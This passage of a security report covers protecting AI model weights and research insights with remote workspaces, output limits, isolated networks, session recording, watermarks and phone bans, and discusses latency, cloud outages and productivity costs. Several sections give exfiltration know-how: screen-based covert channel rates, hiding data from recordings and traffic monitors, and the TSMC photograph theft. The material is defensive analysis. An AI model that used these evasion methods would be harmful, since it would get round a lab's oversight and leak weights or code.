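RAND advises labs to base the calculation on four-bit copies and to leave a large margin by treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size. A terabyte then counts as 100 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take that much, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The quota therefore protects well against one infected laptop but poorly against someone who has taken over the login system. A lab would do better to set the yearly total first and divide it among its researchers. If the total is one percent of 100 gigabytes, they share one gigabyte a year, which is enough for text logs but tight for a team that works with graphs.

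The 400-kilobyte limit can't apply to a virtual desktop's video stream, because a session that averages five megabits per second would use it up in less than a second. The lab has to put the limit between the server that holds the weights and the remote workspace, so that the screen shows only results that reached the workspace within the limit.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do it great harm. The arithmetic supports the first group where researchers mostly need numbers and short logs. RAND notes that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protection.

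#### An isolated network

In the third arrangement, engineers can handle the weights freely, but only on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. Information on the screen can then leave only in someone's memory or on paper, and RAND assumes neither can hold much of a model. This arrangement costs more, is harder to scale, and rules out connecting from a laptop elsewhere.

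Many existing debugging tools and programs for studying a model's inner workings need full access to the weights. RAND acknowledges that these tools fit none of the three arrangements, so their users would have to change them or work in the isolated room.

RAND also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 may have the output-limited access, up to 50 may use the isolated network, and up to 20 may copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each copy of the full weights.

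### Reading and photographing insights

Output limits designed to protect weights do little to stop insights from leaving. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a server can return 20 files of training code like the one in the earlier example. Someone reading English at 250 words a minute reads 15,000 words in an hour, which is only about 200 bits of text per second, less than a quarter of RAND's limit. A researcher would need to remember only a few of those words to pass on a new training method.

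For anything too detailed to remember, there are notes and photographs. One photograph of a screen can hold about 50 lines of code.

A person can copy secrets from a screen with just a camera, as happened at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, had left TSMC for a supplier, Tokyo Electron. In August 2023 he met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file about the company's 2-nanometre manufacturing process on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it, according to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft*. In May 2025 Chen did much the same at the home of another employee, Ko Yi-ping, who had opened a secret file over a remote connection.

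Taipei Times (2026) reports that TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025, nearly two years after the meeting with Wu. Prosecutors alleged that Tokyo Electron had used the material to improve its equipment and win a bid to supply TSMC. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, Wu to three and Ko to two.

The case involved a commercial rival, and according to WOKV, the judge thought Chen mainly wanted to do better at his own job. But a spy who had recruited Wu or Ko could have used the same method. Keeping the file off the laptop's drive would have made no difference at Ko's home, because Chen only needed to see it.

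This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires, the central principle for protecting insights. The experts they consulted rated recruitment and other human weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. Remote workspaces make compartments easier to enforce, because the lab decides centrally which repositories each workspace can open. Someone who lets a visitor photograph the screen can then expose one project rather than the whole company's work. The drawback is that colleagues on other projects who might have improved the work can't see it either.

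### Recording sessions

Many remote-access products can record a session as video, and some also record keystrokes. In the InfoconDB summary of his 2015 talk, Latter claimed that virtual desktops, jump hosts and data-loss-prevention software have "no effect on the outcome". Duo makes an exception for systems that monitor every keystroke and display. CyberEye's patterns would be plainly visible in a recording, even if Wei is right that they set off no alarms because antivirus programs and firewalls can't interpret them.

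At PTP-RAT's rate, the whole screen fills with coloured noise that changes about once a second. Ordinary work looks nothing like this, so a simple program could flag the noise. Copying the weights this way would take days, so an alert within an hour would come in time to save nearly all of them. But 50 megabytes of code would take only about a minute, so to protect code the lab would have to cut off the session automatically within seconds, and accept that this will occasionally interrupt someone who is watching a video or studying a noisy image.

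An attacker can also send the data more slowly or disguise it. *Passive Screen-to-Camera Communication* (2024) describes research on altering videos so that a phone camera can read hidden data that viewers don't notice. Someone checking a recording by eye could easily miss it too. Disguise normally leaves less room for data, which slows the theft of weights but is less of an obstacle to stealing code.

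Measuring traffic volume is less reliable than examining the picture. From level 3, RAND asks labs to watch for unusual increases in throughput. This works well on a server that normally returns a few kilobytes, but a virtual desktop may already send about 18 gigabytes in a working day. An attacker who replaced the picture with data could in principle send a 250-gigabyte copy of the weights in 14 working days without raising the daily total.

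A session recording doesn't show a phone in front of the monitor, so photographing 20 pages looks the same as reading them. The recording can still help the lab work out later which pages a suspect opened. The lab needs to keep some record for a long time, since Ding's uploads went unnoticed for 19 months and the first TSMC photographs for nearly two years.

Video of users' sessions needs even more protection than the workspace's logs, because years of it would put the insights from all the lab's projects in one place. A lab could delete the video after a few weeks and keep a much smaller log of who opened which file, and when, for several years. The lab would lose some evidence, but a thief would learn much less from the log. The lab could keep video longer for the few sessions in which users can change the code protecting the weights.

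### Visible and hidden watermarks

A watermark adds the session's identity to the displayed image, so that a photograph of the screen can be traced to that session. Visible watermarks may show the user's name and the time in faint text across the screen. Citrix offers watermarks of this kind, and Azure Virtual Desktop can display QR codes that identify the connection. Seeing their own name on the screen may deter people from photographing it.

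A hidden watermark alters the picture too slightly for the user to notice. About 30 bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 employees and the minute of the year. The research on hidden data in videos suggests that a phone camera could pick up such a mark. A lab would still have to test whether it survives the remote desktop's compression followed by a photograph taken at an angle.

Both kinds of watermark help only if the lab eventually sees the photograph, which may happen if an employee gives it to a journalist or police search a competitor's office. An intelligence service has no reason to show the photograph to outsiders, and it can retype the text for its engineers without the mark. Someone who copies a page by hand also leaves out the watermark. Against states, watermarks therefore mostly just make the employees they recruit more nervous.

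Watermarks can also point to the wrong person. Domino Theory reports that another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to enter the company's database and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of secret files. A watermark based on the login would have identified the colleague. Requiring a touch of a hardware key would make the watermark better evidence of who was looking at the screen, but not proof.

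### Frame-rate caps

Halving a display's frame rate halves the rate at which data can leave through it, but a lab would have to cut the frame rate much further to protect weights. Most of the published tools already work at low frame rates. A cap of five frames a second would make scrolling unpleasant and would not have slowed CyberEye at all. A full high-definition screen carrying three bits per pixel would stay within RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour only if the lab allowed about one new frame every two hours.

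Lowering the picture quality reduces how many bits each pixel can reliably carry, but the text must stay readable. A screen with 50 lines of code shows about two kilobytes of text. Even if the picture carried only those characters, paging through one screen a second would transmit 16 kilobits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 16 years to copy, but 50 megabytes of code would take seven hours.

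Caps might therefore make sense for a session that must be able to read weights and needs only a plain text display. In other sessions, they make work harder without preventing code from leaving. A lab that has already put the weights behind one of RAND's interfaces gains little from caps.

### Phone bans

A phone ban directly addresses the simplest attack, but the lab can enforce it only in rooms it controls. RAND includes a ban on unauthorised devices at level 4 for weights. The ban has to cover visitors and meeting rooms as well as desks, since Wu showed Chen the file in a meeting room at headquarters. Guards also need somewhere to store phones and a way to deal with watches and glasses that contain cameras.

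Banning phones doesn't stop someone from attaching a recorder to the display cable. Latter got his highest rates this way, and it works on a zero client as well as a laptop. RAND's level 3 calls for careful sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, for example once a month. Several of the rates in the table would move a terabyte in less than a month, so the sweeps can't replace keeping the weights out of the session.

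The lab can ask staff to put their phones away when they work at home or in a hotel, but it can't check that they have. It can instead limit what they can open there. The gateway could allow access to ordinary code from anywhere, but to the repositories with the most valuable training methods only from an office where the lab enforces its phone ban. Ko could then have connected from home, but couldn't have opened the file that Chen came to photograph.

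## Latency, offline work and outages

On a virtual desktop, a typed letter appears only after the key press has reached the server and a new picture has come back. If the server is far away, typing feels slow, and if the connection fails, work stops. A laptop with its own copy of the code has neither problem.

### From key press to picture

Arellano-Uson, Magaña and colleagues (2024), in *Categories of Cloud-Based Interactive Applications*, use the term interactivity time for the delay between a user's action and the response on the screen. Under pixel streaming it is roughly this sum:

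delay = input capture + network round trip + server processing + encoding + sending the picture + decoding + display refresh

The sum must also include two short waits. The remote-desktop software picks up a change only when it next captures a frame, and the laptop shows the new picture only at the monitor's next refresh.

Cloud gaming works in much the same way. *Enabling Real-time Neural Recovery for Cloud Gaming on Mobile Devices* (2023) describes a test with a gaming PC as the server and an iPhone 12 as the client. Drawing a frame took 2.9 to 8 milliseconds (ms), encoding it took 4.3 to 5 ms, and sending it took 1.6 to 4 ms. Larger pictures or slower links take longer. *A Benchmarking Framework for Interactive 3D Applications in the Cloud* (2020) reports tests in which the user's input reached the server in under 10 ms, but the pictures took 14 to 35 ms to come back.

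The table adds up the delays in showing one typed letter. The encoding and sending times are based on the gaming measurements, and the rest are plausible assumptions for a code editor.

| Step | Virtual desktop | Remote IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Input capture | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Network round trip | Depends on distance | None |
| Editor inserts and draws the letter | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Average wait for the server's next frame, at 30 a second | 17 ms | None |
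| Encoding | 5 ms | None |
| Sending the picture | 3 ms | None |
| Decoding | 5 ms | None |
| Average wait for the monitor's refresh, at 60 a second | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| Total | 58 ms plus the round trip | 28 ms |

A crowded server or a slow endpoint can add much more delay. *Evaluation of RTT as an estimation of interactivity time for QoE evaluation* (2023), based on six months of measurements at an organisation, concludes that the network round trip alone doesn't capture what remote-desktop users experience. A lab that monitors only its network could therefore miss an overloaded server, and would do better to time some real key presses.

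### Why a remote IDE feels faster

A remote IDE draws each typed letter on the laptop immediately, then sends the edit to the remote workspace, so the distance to the server doesn't affect ordinary typing. Arellano-Uson and colleagues note that Google Docs can do the same, drawing a change locally before the server confirms it.

Latency still matters for anything the laptop can't do locally. Opening a new file, searching the repository or running a test takes at least one round trip. In a terminal, the remote machine normally has to send each typed letter back before it appears, so a researcher may find the editor quick but the terminal sluggish.

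Some terminal programs predict what the remote machine will send back and display it before it arrives. Winstein and Balakrishnan (2012) tested this in Mosh, a replacement for SSH sessions, using recordings of six people's typing over 40 hours of real work. Mosh could show the effect of 70 percent of key presses immediately. Over a 3G phone network, the median delay fell from 503 ms with SSH to less than 5 ms with Mosh.

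### From San Francisco to London

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. San Francisco and London are about 8,600 kilometres apart, so a signal between them takes at least 43 ms each way, or 86 ms for the round trip, regardless of server speed or compression.

Real cables take a longer path, since the shortest line between the two cities runs over northern Canada and Greenland. In June 2025, Microsoft measured a median round trip of 147 ms between its data centres in California and London. The measurement covers Microsoft's own network, so a researcher's home broadband or hotel Wi-Fi would add to that time.

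A gateway can add a lot of latency if it is far off the route between the user and the workspace, but adds little if it is on that route. If a lab gives its London staff workspaces in London but keeps its only gateway in California, each key press travels to California and back, and the picture returns by the same route, so the traffic crosses the Atlantic four times. The table uses Microsoft's medians and the 58 ms from the earlier sum.

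| Set-up for a researcher in London | Network round trip | Letter appears on a virtual desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace and gateway elsewhere in Britain | 7 ms | 65 ms |
| Workspace and gateway in Virginia | 79 ms | 137 ms |
| Workspace and gateway in California | 147 ms | 205 ms |
| Workspace in London, gateway in California | 294 ms | 352 ms |

Regional workspaces therefore help only if the lab also provides regional gateways. A lab can use Microsoft's *Azure Virtual Desktop Experience Estimator* to estimate the round-trip time along a user's actual path through the service to each region. In one example, the round trip takes 30 ms to the nearest region and 94 ms to the eastern United States.

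The workspace also needs to be near its repository. If a program in London reads 5,000 small files one at a time from storage in California, waiting 147 ms for each, the reads will take more than 12 minutes. Copying the repository to London solves this, but the lab then has to guard its code in a second country. The weights can stay in California, because a researcher waiting for a graph from a training job will hardly notice an extra 147 ms.

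### How much delay people notice

People notice delay most when they drag something. *Single-tap Latency Reduction with Single- or Double- tap Prediction* (2024) reviews experiments in which people using touchscreens could notice a delay of 11 ms when dragging and 69 ms when tapping. Dragging performance began to suffer above 25 ms. Small delays are easier to notice on a touchscreen than with a mouse, because the user can see the gap between finger and object.

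MacKenzie and Ware (1993) had volunteers select targets using a mouse with different pointer delays. At 225 ms, they took 64 percent longer than with almost no delay, and their error rate roughly tripled. The delay in the California example is close to that, at 205 ms, so a researcher in London might find selecting text or resizing a window more annoying than typing.

People wait more patiently for results than for their typing to appear. *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026), a study of delay in real-time applications, cites research in which users couldn't reliably detect a delay under 500 ms but could detect one over a second. It also describes a web-search experiment in which users showed clear signs of annoyance only after about seven to ten seconds. A remote IDE benefits from this difference because it responds immediately to typing and makes the researcher wait mostly for searches and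 test results.

Studies of thin clients give less exact limits. Tolia, Andersen and Satyanarayanan (2006), in *Quantifying interactive user experience on thin clients*, found that thin clients work well on a nearly ideal network, but that their adequacy depends heavily on the application and the connection. They classed a response within 150 ms as crisp, and one between 150 ms and a second as noticeable to annoying. Casas, Seufert and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of experience in remote virtual desktop services*, tested 52 people on a Citrix virtual desktop while varying delay and bandwidth. They warn that user experience becomes a bottleneck when remote desktops move from office networks to the wider internet.

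Vendors' advice allows more latency. Vagon, which sells cloud desktops, says users start to feel lag at a round trip of about 100 ms, and expects it to get worse above 200 ms. Workspot says in *How to Benchmark a Cloud Desktop Service* that specialists generally advise against virtual desktops above 300 ms. That matches the International Telecommunication Union's limit of 150 ms in each direction, which Magaña, Sesma and colleagues (2019) quote in *Remote access protocols for Desktop-as-a-Service solutions*.

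The vendors' figures cover only the network round trip, while those from the touchscreen experiments include every delay between the finger and the screen. With a 300 ms round trip and 58 ms of other delays, a typed letter takes 358 ms to appear. Staff will probably be unhappy if a lab treats the vendors' upper limit as its target.

A lab could reasonably use one set of virtual desktops for staff on its own continent and host others in regions closer to staff elsewhere. Remote IDEs remain usable over much longer distances, but they send text to the laptop. If a lab chose pixel streaming to avoid that and a few of its people work abroad, it should try giving them workspaces in a closer region before switching to remote IDEs.

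### Planes and hotels

On many planes, internet traffic goes through a satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A request and its reply each travel up and down, which takes nearly half a second even at the speed of light, well beyond Workspot's 300 ms. Newer satellites orbit only a few hundred kilometres up and add far less delay, so whether a virtual desktop works on a flight depends on the airline.

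Hotel networks are often crowded, and pixel streaming uses more bandwidth than people expect. Magaña and colleagues replayed recorded office work, web browsing and video watching on several remote desktops. They found that browsing could produce more traffic than video, because the server had to draw and send every animation on a page. A researcher on a bad connection may therefore get a better session by closing a documentation site open in another window.

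Many hotels also require guests to accept terms on a web page before they can go online. A zero client has no browser to open that page. A locked-down laptop may block the page until its VPN connects, but the VPN can't connect until the guest accepts the terms. Using a phone as a hotspot usually avoids the problem.

A researcher need not lose any work when the connection drops, because the workspace keeps running and they can return to the same open files and training jobs. Strict login rules make reconnecting less convenient. If the lab requires a new touch of the security key for every connection, unreliable Wi-Fi could mean touching it every few minutes.

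### Countries that block or inspect encrypted traffic

Some governments deliberately interfere with the connection. China blocks many VPNs that it has not approved, and in November 2021 its filters also began blocking some connections because their contents looked random, which is how well-encrypted data looks. Russia has blocked common VPN protocols, including WireGuard. A session that worked one day of a trip may fail the next, and disguising the traffic could break local law and put the traveller at risk.

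Governments may also try to inspect encrypted traffic. In 2019 Kazakhstan told internet users to install a government certificate, which would have let the state decrypt their web traffic and encrypt it again before passing it on. The makers of the main browsers blocked the certificate. A lab can stop staff from installing such certificates on managed laptops, and its remote-access software should refuse to connect if the gateway's identity doesn't match. This cuts the researcher off but keeps the interceptor from reading the session.

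A foreign SIM card often avoids local filters because the phone company usually routes roaming data through its home country before it reaches the internet. The data travels farther as a result, and the local network can still see where the phone is and when it is active.

### What to carry when there is no connection

The simplest way to let a traveller work offline is to copy a few files to the laptop, but these may contain the lab's newest training method, because people take the files they are working on. This is a risk even with twenty files, which are only 0.4 percent of the 5,000-file repository in the earlier examples. Having the laptop delete the files after a week doesn't help much, because they would remain on any copy someone had made of its drive.

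| Arrangement | What the traveller can still do | Protection given up |
|---|---|---|
| Cached files on an encrypted laptop | Read and edit the chosen files | Those files depend on the encryption and on the owner not having to unlock it |
| Travel laptop with public material only | Read papers, prepare talks and work on open-source code | Little at first, but any new ideas the traveller writes down are on the drive |
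| No sensitive work on the road | Meetings, reading and ordinary correspondence | None by design, but people under pressure may turn to personal devices |

Caching files on laptops may be acceptable if the lab is mainly worried about ordinary theft. It is a poor defense against a state intelligence service, because it puts sensitive files back on the laptop, which remote workspaces were meant to prevent. For most trips, a travel laptop holding only public material is a better choice, provided the lab never connects it to the internal network and wipes or replaces it afterwards.

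The strictest rule is also the easiest to explain, and a lab at RAND's ISL4 must already follow it for insights. The lab can reduce the loss by letting travellers use an approved office at their destination.

### The Azure outage of April 2026

An outage of the service behind the workspaces stops everyone's work, while a broken laptop stops only one person's. If a lab of 1,000 people loses one eight-hour day to an outage, it loses 8,000 hours, about as much as four people work in a year.

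On Friday 24 April 2026, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud failed in its East US region, in Virginia. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, reproduced in Workspot's *VM Connectivity Issues* (2026), the disruption lasted 12 hours and 45 minutes, from 7:30 am to 8:15 pm Eastern time. Customers had difficulty starting or changing machines, and a smaller group intermittently lost contact with machines already running, including Azure Virtual Desktop sessions.

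The fault was in a service that passes network settings to Azure's servers. One part of it malfunctioned and failed to switch to its backup. Microsoft suspected a recent update and began restoring an older version, but similar failures spread through all three of the region's zones, which are physically separate groups of data centres. One zone that seemed to have recovered failed again. Spreading desktops across the zones would have protected customers only partially, and Microsoft advised those with critical work to use more than one region.

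Illinois State University's *Azure Virtual Desktop Outage* (2026) describes how the outage affected one customer. From 8:30 a.m., people who tried to open remote applications could get an error saying that no resources were available. The university had no workaround, and some users still couldn't connect nearly eight hours later.

### Short-lived workspaces in an outage

Outages often prevent new sessions from starting without interrupting existing ones. In February 2026, a misconfiguration at Microsoft disrupted Azure for more than ten hours (Singal, 2026, *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours*). Horizon Cloud Service (2026), a virtual desktop provider, reported trouble starting new sessions but no effect on active ones.

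The same happened at Amazon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage of about 14 and a half hours in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. Two automated programs updating the same address record interfered with each other and left it empty, so other systems couldn't find a database they relied on. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but customers couldn't start new ones for much of the outage. Some people also couldn't sign in, and the service that issues temporary credentials had two periods of errors.

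Two of the measures that protect a workspace from malware also make it more vulnerable to outages. A lab that deletes every workspace at night needs to start hundreds of new machines in the morning, and a workspace whose tokens last an hour needs the token service to keep working. A lab with permanent keys and machines that were already running might have barely noticed the Amazon outage. The security benefits probably still justify both measures, but a lab should be able to postpone the nightly deletion when its provider is having problems, without weakening its other controls.

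### When the gateway fails or the lab shuts it

The workspaces may be running normally while nobody can reach them. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure that began on 30 September 2026 and lasted five hours and 45 minutes. A paused set of updates resumed on many network gateways at once and overloaded the system that configures them. Customers had intermittent trouble managing several services, including Azure's VPN gateway, and some lost the private connections between their sites and Azure.

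The failure affected 33 regions, including the California and London regions from the earlier example. A second region therefore gives less protection than it appears to if the same company runs both and updates them with the same software. Microsoft said customers could have done nothing to avoid this failure.

A lab may also have to close its own gateway, as many organisations considered doing during the NetScaler attacks a few days earlier. Remote staff then lose access as they would in an accidental outage, but the lab can't say when it will be safe to reopen it.

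The endpoints can also fail together. In January 2026, a Windows security update broke the login prompt that many people used to reach Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365, according to TechRadar's *Unable to access Microsoft Cloud PC?* (2026). Microsoft told them to connect through a browser or an older client program until it had a fix. The update would not have affected thin clients that don't run Windows, but a bad update from their own maker could disable a whole fleet of identical devices at once. Updating a tenth of the devices first would limit the damage.

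Preparing for these failures costs money and weakens security somewhat. The lab has to reserve capacity in a standby region in advance, because demand elsewhere would rise sharply if a whole region failed. Workspot's *Azure East US Capacity Constraints Impacting Virtual Desktop Availability* (2026) reported in May 2026 that high demand alone had left East US short of machines. The standby region also needs a recent copy of the code, with the same protection as the original.

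A lab could keep a second gateway from a different maker, switched off so that attackers can't reach it, and patch it before each use. If both gateways are closed, staff could work from an office with a private line to the workspaces, as long as that line doesn't depend on the equipment that failed. The staff who repair the system also need their instructions and colleagues' phone numbers stored outside it, and a short printed copy in a safe would do.

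## What remote-only work costs machine learning researchers

Remote-only work slows researchers day to day through small delays, missing tools and requests for permission. An outage can stop a lab for a day, but outages are rare. Machine learning researchers already do their heaviest computing remotely, so working only remotely slows the rest of their work.

### A researcher's day

Training runs need accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) and often use datasets too large for any laptop, so they run on a cluster whatever the lab's rules about laptops. The table divides up an eight-hour day, using illustrative hours. Many researchers already edit their code on a remote machine.

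| Part of the day | Hours | Where it usually happens | What remote-only work changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking overnight training runs and starting new ones | 1 | On the cluster | Very little |
| Editing code | 2 | On the laptop or in a remote IDE | Typing may lag on a virtual desktop |
| Small experiments and debugging | 1.5 | Often on the laptop | The researcher needs a workspace, but it may be faster than the laptop |
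| Plotting and studying results | 1 | Often in a notebook on the laptop | Results stay on the server, and interactive graphs may respond slowly |
| Reading papers and searching the web | 1 | In the laptop's browser | The lab may require a separate desktop or device |
| Writing, chat and meetings | 1.5 | On the laptop | Copying a graph or a few lines of code into a document takes extra steps |

The cluster does nearly all the computing, but only one hour of a researcher's eight-hour day is already fully remote. If the work in the other seven hours took 2 percent longer, each researcher would lose about eight minutes a day. At 10 percent, each would lose 42 minutes, and a lab with 1,000 researchers would lose the work of about 88 of them. The dispute over remote-only work is largely about which of these figures is closer to the truth, and no AI lab has published a measurement that would settle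 it.

### What software companies measured

The best available figures come from ordinary software companies. Most of them moved developers to remote machines because their code had outgrown laptops, and security was a secondary reason. Gergely's *Why are Cloud Development Environments Spiking in Popularity, Now?* lists larger codebases, the spread of remote work and concern about code leaks among the causes. It also cites LinkedIn data showing that a video call made common tasks on a developer's laptop two to four times slower.

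After Uber merged thousands of repositories into a few very large ones, building the software on a laptop took too long, so it gave developers remote containers with up to 48 processor cores. Uber's *Devpod* (2022) reports that average builds ran 1.8 times faster than on laptops, and long, complex ones 2.5 times faster. At 1.8 times, someone who runs two ten-minute laptop builds a day would save about nine minutes, slightly more than the 2 percent loss in the example above. Git, the program that tracks changes to code, also listed changed files faster on the remote machines at first. The laptops improved once Uber changed how they handled the repository, so part of that advantage didn't depend on working remotely.

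At the chat company Slack, copying the main repository to a laptop took nearly 30 minutes. With the remote system, developers could get a fresh environment in under 90 seconds, according to Slack, and set-up time for new staff fell from about an hour to a few minutes. The company released the system to everyone in October 2021, and by the end of January more than 90 percent of its engineers had switched completely. More than 400 engineers regularly worked on the main repository's code, according to DX's interview *Remote development at Slack*.

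GitHub (2021) reported the most striking improvement, from 45 minutes to ten seconds to create a workspace, but this compares its early remote workspaces with its later ones. At first, each new workspace had to copy a 13-gigabyte repository and install everything the code needed. Even then the application wouldn't run, because 14 years of set-up scripts assumed a Mac. GitHub fixed this partly by preparing a pool of finished workspaces in advance. Developers also gained time compared with working on their Macs, where switching to a different version of the code had often meant a 45-minute set-up. However, GitHub sells the product and published the account on the day it began offering the product to organisations. About 600 engineers moved to the remote workspaces, according to The Changelog's *Changelog Interviews*.

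LinkedIn saw a similarly large gain. Pai Kasturi writes in *Building in the Cloud with Remote Development* that build times there fell from ten minutes to ten seconds. A faster processor couldn't account for a 60-fold improvement, so most of it probably came from work the servers had done beforehand.

Google and Meta have worked this way for longer but have published less about its effect on productivity. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, a 2016 article, describes a system that shows developers the whole codebase as if it were on their own machine but stores the files they change in the cloud. The average workspace held fewer than ten files. *A Meta developer's workflow* (Mitchell, 2022) describes how many developers at Meta carry a MacBook but write their code on a Linux server. They can borrow a server for the day, and their personal files carry over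 to the next one, which comes with the common tools already loaded. Neither account compares output before and after the move to remote development, but both show that thousands of engineers can work this way for years.

These adoption rates are successes for productivity, but they are too low for a lab that wants no code on laptops, because a spy can target the people who haven't switched.

| Company | Share who had switched | Who might still have worked locally |
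|---|---|---|
| Google, according to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* | Over 80 percent of the repository's users | Up to 5,000 of 25,000 developers |
| Uber, November 2022 | Over 60 percent | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 engineers |
| Slack, January 2022 | Over 90 percent | Up to 40 of about 400 engineers |

### Discord and Shopify

The chat service Discord says that no remote set-up can match the speed of working on the laptop itself, and that its developers suffered delays and dropped connections on unstable networks. It ran into these problems only after the move, and admits that it should have built tools to diagnose them earlier. In 2023 it replaced its shared containers with virtual machines and adopted better networking software, and the complaints about high latency and lost connections stopped. A lab that judges remote development by its first attempt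 might give up too early.

Discord also found that it had to set a firm date to end back-end development on MacBooks, since some people would always resist the change. It recruited enthusiasts from different departments to test the system first. It also spent a lot of time on training and documentation, which still didn't meet everyone's needs.

The e-commerce company Shopify is the main counterexample. Shopify's *The Journey to Cloud Development* describes how the company built a remote system called Spin after its software outgrew laptops. Early users found the first version awkward because they had to edit code in one place and run it in another. Shopify rebuilt the system twice, ending with something close to a laptop in the cloud, and had moved all Spin users to that version by January 2022.

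*Nix-based development environments at Shopify (reprise)* (Heinrichs, 2025) reports that Shopify had moved back from cloud to local development over the previous year. Heinrichs's summary of the talk gives no reason. One plausible explanation is Nix, a tool that builds the same software environment on any machine, which Shopify adopted at about the same time. Reliable laptop setup would remove one of the main problems that Spin was meant to solve. If that explains the move, it is weak evidence about whether remote work is unpleasant, but it does suggest that companies without a security reason to work remotely may return to laptops once laptops work well enough.

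### Why these figures say little about research

Most of the measured gains from remote development environments came from replacing a slow build or a difficult set-up on a laptop. Research code is mostly written in Python, which often needs no long build, and the slow part of a researcher's work already runs on the cluster, so a lab should expect smaller gains than Uber's. Uber offered a version of its remote environment for machine learning, and LinkedIn had one for AI staff, but neither company published separate results for these versions.

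The companies also chose what to publish. Uber cites surveys in which developers said they felt more productive, but those who disliked the system could stay on their laptops. None of the companies ran a controlled comparison. Build speed is also a poor measure of research, where a month of mostly failed experiments may yield one good idea.

A bigger problem is that these developers could mostly still copy text to their laptops, browse the web and install what they liked. The figures therefore measure the effect of moving work to a server and almost none of the effect of the restrictions a lab facing a state intelligence service would add, such as a disabled clipboard, vetted packages and a short list of permitted internet addresses. Those restrictions may well hinder researchers more than the move itself does.

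A lab could measure how much the restrictions slow research by applying the full set to half of its research teams for two months, then swapping the groups. It would record how long each team took to get from an idea to a first result, how many experiments it finished and how often people had to wait for permission. Research output varies so much that a trial of this size would probably miss a 5 percent drop, but it should detect a 50 percent drop.

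### What researchers object to

Some objections are about losing familiar tools. swyx (2022), in *Talk Notes for The End of Localhost (Infobip Shift 2022)*, records developers' replies to his suggestion that local development might be ending. One wanted to code on a plane, and another reply was "cold dead hands". Employers can address much of the concern about tools. GitHub first designed its remote system on the assumption that everyone would use the VS Code editor, then added a way for people who preferred the older editors Vim and Emacs to connect. Slack let engineers copy their personal settings into each new environment. Nobody has an equally good solution for working on a plane without a connection.

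Slow approvals may do more harm to research than to ordinary software development. Suppose a researcher reads a paper and wants to try its method, which needs a library the lab hasn't vetted. If the review takes an hour, the researcher can do something else and come back, but if it takes three days, the researcher may never test the idea, and the loss won't appear in any record. The lab can shorten the wait by approving common libraries in advance and by providing a separate workspace, with no access to the lab's code, where people can try unfamiliar libraries immediately.

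Researchers also worry about sharing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because protecting what people say and write restricts more of their daily work. ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule they consider particularly hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several fields. The compartments cause that difficulty, so it would exist on laptops too. Within a compartment, remote work can make sharing easier. GitHub's engineers could send a colleague a link to the running program instead of asking them to rebuild it, and Slack's could work together in the same environment.

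The objection about distrust is harder to answer with better tools. Starting at ISL3, the same framework includes software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff, and ISL4 adds searches of people leaving secure workspaces and a duty to report certain relationships. A researcher could reasonably take this as an accusation. It helps if the rules apply equally to executives and the lab explains that access records can also clear an innocent person. Even so, some researchers may leave, and those who join a competitor take years of know-how with them, possibly more than a thief would find on a laptop. A lab that drives people away in the name of security could therefore end up protecting its insights less well.

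By contrast, Yonatan Cale, who worked under stricter rules for about six years as a developer on an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection), calls it annoying but workable. He thinks an AI lab could build a more comfortable environment than governments have, if it took the project seriously. He also argues for starting early, because a lab that finds now that home working is a problem can allow it for the time being and try opening a secure office near the people affected. If the lab waits until the threat is urgent, its security staff will have no time for experiments and will ban home working.

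His experience is useful because he worked behind an air gap, which is more restrictive than the remote workspaces most labs would use. But he was writing software rather than doing machine learning research, and developers now use outside AI tools much more than they did then. A lab can run its own models inside an isolated network, but each tool from another company would need a separate agreement and its own servers there, and the lab may decide that most of them aren't worth the effort.

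### From 20 percent to a factor of ten

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, proposed giving researchers locked-down laptops that are in effect portable thin clients, with no ports for copying data. They were responding to two leaks of model weights, from Meta and the French company Mistral, which happened after the companies had shared the models with outsiders.

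According to the proposal, remote-only work can also give more freedom to people whom a company would otherwise shut out. After a leak, a company might only let outside auditors send questions to a model and read its answers. Volkov and colleagues consider this too restrictive for a good audit, and say that studying a model's inner workings is almost impossible without access to its gradients. A locked-down laptop would let auditors work with the model itself, while making it much slower to copy anything out.

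They did not estimate how much the laptops would reduce productivity. For their stricter proposal, in which auditors would work in a secure room without phones or other devices, they asked whether productivity would fall by 20 percent, a factor of two or a factor of ten, but left the answer to later work. At a lab of 1,000 people, that would be equivalent to losing 200, 500 or 900 of them. A lab might accept the smallest loss in exchange for protection from a state, but is unlikely to accept the largest. The laptops should reduce productivity less than the room would, because people can take them home and keep their phones, though that also makes the laptops less secure.

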